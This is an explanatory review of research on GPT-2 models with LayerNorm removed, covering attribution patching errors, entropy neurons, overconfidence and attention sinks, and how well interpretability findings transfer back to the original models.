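Removing LayerNorm also makes attribution easier in the inner layers. The weighted sum that enters an MLP neuron splits exactly among the components that wrote to the stream before it, with coefficients that depend only on the weights. But the neuron then applies GELU, GPT-2's activation function, which is nonlinear. Suppose one component contributes 1 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2. The neuron's activation is GELU(−1), or about −0.16, and without the second component it would be GELU(1), or about 0.84. These values don't determine how much of the −0.16 to attribute to each component.

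Removing LayerNorm still leaves attention nonlinear. A head's attention score from one position to another is the dot product of a query and a key. Without LayerNorm, this score splits exactly into terms for pairs of components, one from each position, plus bias terms. Softmax then normalizes the scores across all positions, so changing one score changes every attention weight.

Exact DLA also doesn't account for erasure. If GELU-4L had no LayerNorm, DLA would still give a large score to the head whose output later heads mostly cancel, and that score would be the head's true direct effect. Baroni and colleagues write in their blog post that exact linear attribution doesn't solve every problem in mechanistic interpretability.

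### Why attribution patching was expected to improve

Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation one wants to test. For a prompt of 15 tokens, patching the residual stream at each position before each of GPT-2 small's 12 blocks takes 180 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $f$ is the quantity of interest, such as a logit difference, and $a$ is an activation, the estimate is

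$$\Delta\approx\nabla_a f(x_{\text{corr}})\cdot\big(a(x_{\text{clean}})-a(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{clean}}$ is a prompt that the model answers correctly and $x_{\text{corr}}$ is an altered version that leads to a different answer. The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in the activation, and the formula assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the size of the change.

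Baroni and colleagues quote Neel Nanda, who described the method in a 2023 post, as calling LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". Lengthening or shortening the stream doesn't change LayerNorm's output, so the gradient along the stream's own direction is zero, which is also why gradient contributions summed to zero. The estimate therefore leaves out any part of a patch that lies in that direction.

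A small example shows that normalization can make attribution patching get the sign of an effect wrong. Suppose the model divides a vector of two numbers by its length, and the logit is three times the first entry of the result plus the second. On the corrupted prompt the stream is (1, 0), for a logit of 3. On the clean prompt it is (0, 1), for a logit of 1. Patching in the clean stream therefore changes the logit by −2. The gradient at (1, 0) is (0, 1), and the change in the stream is (−1, 1), so attribution patching estimates an effect of +1. This estimate includes what the new direction adds but omits the loss of the old one. If the model divided by a constant of 1 instead, the gradient would be (3, 1) and the estimate would be exactly −2.

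The error is much smaller for small patches. Changing the stream from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1) raises the logit by about 0.085, and the estimate is 0.1. The error should therefore be largest when a researcher patches the whole residual stream.

### The test and its null result

Baroni and colleagues tested this case with 480 prompts from the name task that Wang and colleagues had studied. They varied the names, places and objects, paired each prompt with counterparts covering every order of the names, and kept the number of tokens and the positions of the names fixed. They then patched the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching was known to perform poorly in models with LayerNorm.

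They ran both methods on three versions of GPT-2 small: the original, the vanilla fine-tuned model and the LayerNorm-free model. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors of attribution patching over all token positions in each fine-tuned model, then subtracted the LayerNorm-free model's sum from the vanilla model's. A positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm had reduced the error. The average difference across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, in units of normalized logit difference.

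If we treat GPT-2 small's 12 layers as independent, the standard error is about 0.024 and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.08 to +0.03, which includes zero. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Baroni and colleagues give the change in error but not the size of the error itself, so it is hard to express the interval as a percentage. They do report that the estimates looked very similar across layers in all three models.

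The result is good evidence that LayerNorm is not the main obstacle to attribution patching on this task. The comparison is with the vanilla model, so the extra training on OpenWebText can't have hidden an improvement. The test was also run where LayerNorm should have done the most damage.

The result is weaker evidence about how much error LayerNorm causes in the original model. In an ordinary GPT-2, the inner LayerNorms keep the inputs to attention and the MLP layers at a fixed length, apart from the gain, however long the patched stream is. Without them, a patch can also change the length of those inputs, which could push softmax or GELU further from the range where a linear estimate works. Removing LayerNorm might therefore have eliminated one source of error but added another. Repeating the activation patching in the vanilla model, with every scale held at its value from the corrupted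 run, would test this. If attribution patching came much closer to these results when its gradients were also computed with constant scales, LayerNorm would be responsible for a large part of its error after all.

The paper concludes that the limitations "likely" come from other nonlinearities, while the blog post says they "must". The paper's wording seems more accurate. The experiment covers only one narrow task and patches only the whole residual stream. Single heads and neurons usually have outputs with much smaller norms than the stream, so LayerNorm should cause less error for them, and removing it may help even less.

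None of this conflicts with the exactness of DLA, which depends only on the final LayerNorm. A patch applied before any block, even the last, still passes through attention and an MLP layer. If Baroni and colleagues had also patched the stream after the last block, attribution patching would have been exact for logit differences in the LayerNorm-free model.

### Entropy neurons with no scale to change

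Entropy neurons adjust the model's confidence by changing the final normalization scale, so they should lose this effect when the scale is constant. To test this, Baroni and colleagues ranked the neurons in the last MLP layer by the length of each neuron's output vector divided by how much its effect varied across the vocabulary. Neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 ranked highest in all three versions of GPT-2 Medium.

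The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average on 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile. This raised the original model's loss for all three neurons, most for neuron 3144, but had no effect on the LayerNorm-free model's loss.

This was close to inevitable, because a neuron in the last layer has no later layer to influence, and if it moves every logit by the same amount while the scale stays fixed, it can't change the probabilities. The experiment does rule out that fine-tuning gave the neurons a new function. They still write long vectors into the directions that the unembedding ignores, but those vectors no longer affect the output, so DLA scores in the LayerNorm-free model don't miss any effect from these neurons.

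Ablating the same neurons in the vanilla model, which was fine-tuned but kept its LayerNorms, had a much smaller effect than in the original model. This may be partly because fine-tuning slightly shrank the set of directions that the unembedding ignores, but Baroni and colleagues admit that they have no good explanation. So for these neurons, ordinary fine-tuning accounts for some of the weakening, and removing LayerNorm eliminated the remaining effect.

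The neurons also differ between model sizes. According to a figure caption in their blog post, the top three neurons lower confidence in GPT-2 Small but raise it in GPT-2 XL, where the effect is about a tenth as strong. The paper's appendix reports the opposite direction for XL, with ablation of the neurons making the model more confident "rather than" less. This looks like a mix-up between confidence and entropy, since the paper also reports that ablation in GPT-2 Medium lowers entropy and so makes the model more confident.

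### Overconfidence

LayerNorm-free GPT-2 Medium is more confident than the original. Baroni and colleagues measured an average output entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. This is equivalent to spreading probability evenly over about 13 tokens instead of about 17.

Higher confidence is a problem only if accuracy doesn't rise to match it. The expected calibration error measures the average gap between a model's confidence and how often its predictions are right. If predictions made with 70% confidence are right only 65% of the time, the gap for those predictions is 0.05. The calibration error of GPT-2 Medium rose to 0.034 without LayerNorm. The paper prints the original model's error as 0.0019 but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so the figure is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019, which would mean the error rose by a factor of about 1.8.

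The three entropy neurons account for only part of the drop in entropy in Medium. Ablating them together in the original model lowered its entropy by a little over 3%, whereas the LayerNorm-free model's entropy is 11.5% lower. Other entropy neurons and the fine-tuning may also contribute. Baroni and colleagues don't give the entropy or calibration error of the vanilla Medium model, so we can't use their figures to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of removing LayerNorm at that size.

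They do give them for GPT-2 XL, on 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile:

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Vanilla fine-tuned | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| LayerNorm-free | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.025 |

The vanilla model has the lowest entropy here. Fine-tuning increased XL's confidence, and removing LayerNorm, if anything, reversed some of the increase. Calibration error, however, rose only in the LayerNorm-free model, by just 0.003.

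The gap between loss and entropy is another measure of overconfidence. If a model's probabilities match the real frequencies of the next tokens, its average loss equals its average entropy, and a loss above the entropy is a sign of overconfidence. For XL, the gap is 0.146 in the original model, 0.182 in the vanilla model and 0.187 in the LayerNorm-free one. By this measure, fine-tuning caused nearly all of the extra overconfidence. The two measures can disagree because the calibration error compares confidence with accuracy, usually for the top prediction only, while the loss depends on the probability of the correct token wherever it ranks. The paper states that all the LayerNorm-free models are significantly overconfident compared with their counterparts, but the evidence for this is much stronger for Medium than for XL.

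Baroni and colleagues tested whether disabling entropy neurons could explain all of the performance GPT-2 Small lost when LayerNorm was removed. They ablated the top three entropy neurons in the vanilla model, and its entropy then matched that of the LayerNorm-free model, at about 2.785. But the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06, compared with 0.065 on the filtered Pile before the ablation, so the disabled neurons seem to explain very little of the lost performance.

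The researchers suggest that attention and MLP layers without LayerNorm receive input vectors whose lengths vary more, which could make the layers worse at representing uncertainty. They haven't tested this. The 2026 slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

### The first token loses its length but keeps much of its attention

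In ordinary GPT-2 models, the residual stream grows much longer at the first position than at other positions. Baroni and colleagues found that in the LayerNorm-free version of GPT-2 Medium, its length at the first position stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer, much like at the other positions. The fine-tuned vanilla model still shows the growth, so fine-tuning alone didn't remove it. The penalty on uneven scales didn't remove it either, since the growth also disappeared in runs without the penalty.

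This is consistent with using a constant scale. In an ordinary model, one vector can grow to several times the usual length because the next LayerNorm will shrink it again. With a constant scale, the vector would still be several times longer than usual when it reached the following layers, so training would favor keeping it shorter.

Researchers have linked the long first vector to attention sinks, in which heads put a large share of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains. Baroni and colleagues found that the proportion of heads giving the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% in the original GPT-2 Medium to 45.3% in the LayerNorm-free version. The confidence intervals, 53.1% to 58.1% and 42.0% to 48.5%, don't overlap. But they give no rate for the vanilla model, so some of the drop could be due to fine-tuning.

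Most of the sinks thus remained without the long vector. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the stream, so a head can probably recognize the first position without relying on the length of its vector. Baroni and colleagues conclude only that the models must have some other way to favour that position. Attention weights therefore remain a poor guide to what a head contributes, even in these models.

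### Does easy removal justify freezing the scale?

Heimersheim concludes that LayerNorm can't be very important for language modelling, because GPT-2 small did almost as well without it, and that the common practice of freezing the scale in ordinary models "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". In a footnote he concedes that the original model doesn't work at all with constant scales, but he considers it a good sign that the model adapts to them easily.

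The removal experiments are fairly strong evidence that GPT-2 does not use LayerNorm for elaborate nonlinear computation. This possibility was worth testing because Eric Winsor had shown in 2022 that a toy model can compute nonlinear functions with LayerNorm as its only nonlinearity. If GPT-2 had relied on LayerNorm in this way, a few hundred steps of training would probably not have been enough to replace it.

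The LayerNorm-free models provide less evidence about DLA, which freezes each scale at the value the model computed instead of using one constant for every text. Neither the original model's collapse under constant scales nor the retrained model's success is therefore evidence for or against DLA. In GPT-2 small, which Heimersheim found easy to convert, DLA's error averaged 49% of the direct effect.

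Another weakness is that a model can use a mechanism it doesn't need, as GPT-2 small does with its name movers. A model has far more opportunity to compensate during retraining than in a single ablated run. A small final loss shows that LayerNorm is replaceable, but not that the original weights made little use of it.

In the original GPT-2 small, for example, freezing the scale hides about 80% of what the entropy neurons do. In the LayerNorm-free models these neurons do nothing, and any resulting increase in average loss is too small to stand out. Their behaviour could therefore be called unimportant for average loss, but not for explaining why GPT-2 makes a low-confidence prediction for a particular token. Heimersheim's "probably" seems fair for the question of which heads write an answer, but too optimistic for questions about confidence.

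### Carrying findings back to the original model

Heimersheim says nobody knows whether findings about a LayerNorm-free model will hold for the original, but he takes some encouragement from other interpretability techniques that have transferred between models. His main goal, a full understanding of any capable language model, doesn't depend on the answer. Baroni and colleagues allow for using their models as stand-ins for the originals, but advise caution because the internals are similar but not identical.

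Their measurements support both halves of that advice. The same entropy neurons rank highest in every version, the unembeddings of the LayerNorm-free and vanilla models are insensitive to almost the same directions, and patching on the name task gives similar results at each layer. But removing LayerNorm changed the length of the first token's vector, the share of attention sinks and the control of confidence. A finding about which heads copy a name therefore seems more likely to carry over than one about the model's confidence.

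Researchers can check a particular finding in the original model with activation patching. Running the same check on the vanilla model would show whether any difference comes from removing LayerNorm or only from the extra training. Studying a single head doesn't require the LayerNorm-free model, because the head's direct effect is easy to calculate in the original. But in the original, direct effects don't add up, and the coefficients between components don't depend only on the weights. The LayerNorm-free models are therefore most useful for studying many components at once, as in attempts to describe a whole model as a sparse graph of interacting parts. Baroni and colleagues suggest this as future work.

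Heimersheim's paper mentions two projects in progress in 2024 that were using his model. Later work on removing normalization includes *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026), a paper on TaperNorm that describes Baroni and colleagues' work as the closest in spirit to its own. This later work is largely about stable removal and more efficient inference, so it adds little to what can be learned about attribution from the LayerNorm-free models.

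Baroni and colleagues didn't test their models for erasure or self-repair, although the models are well suited to such tests. Rushing and Nanda could only estimate LayerNorm's contribution to self-repair indirectly. In a LayerNorm-free model that contribution must be zero, so any remaining self-repair comes from later heads and MLP layers. Comparing it with the same heads' self-repair in the vanilla model would show whether those layers compensate more when the final scale no longer can.
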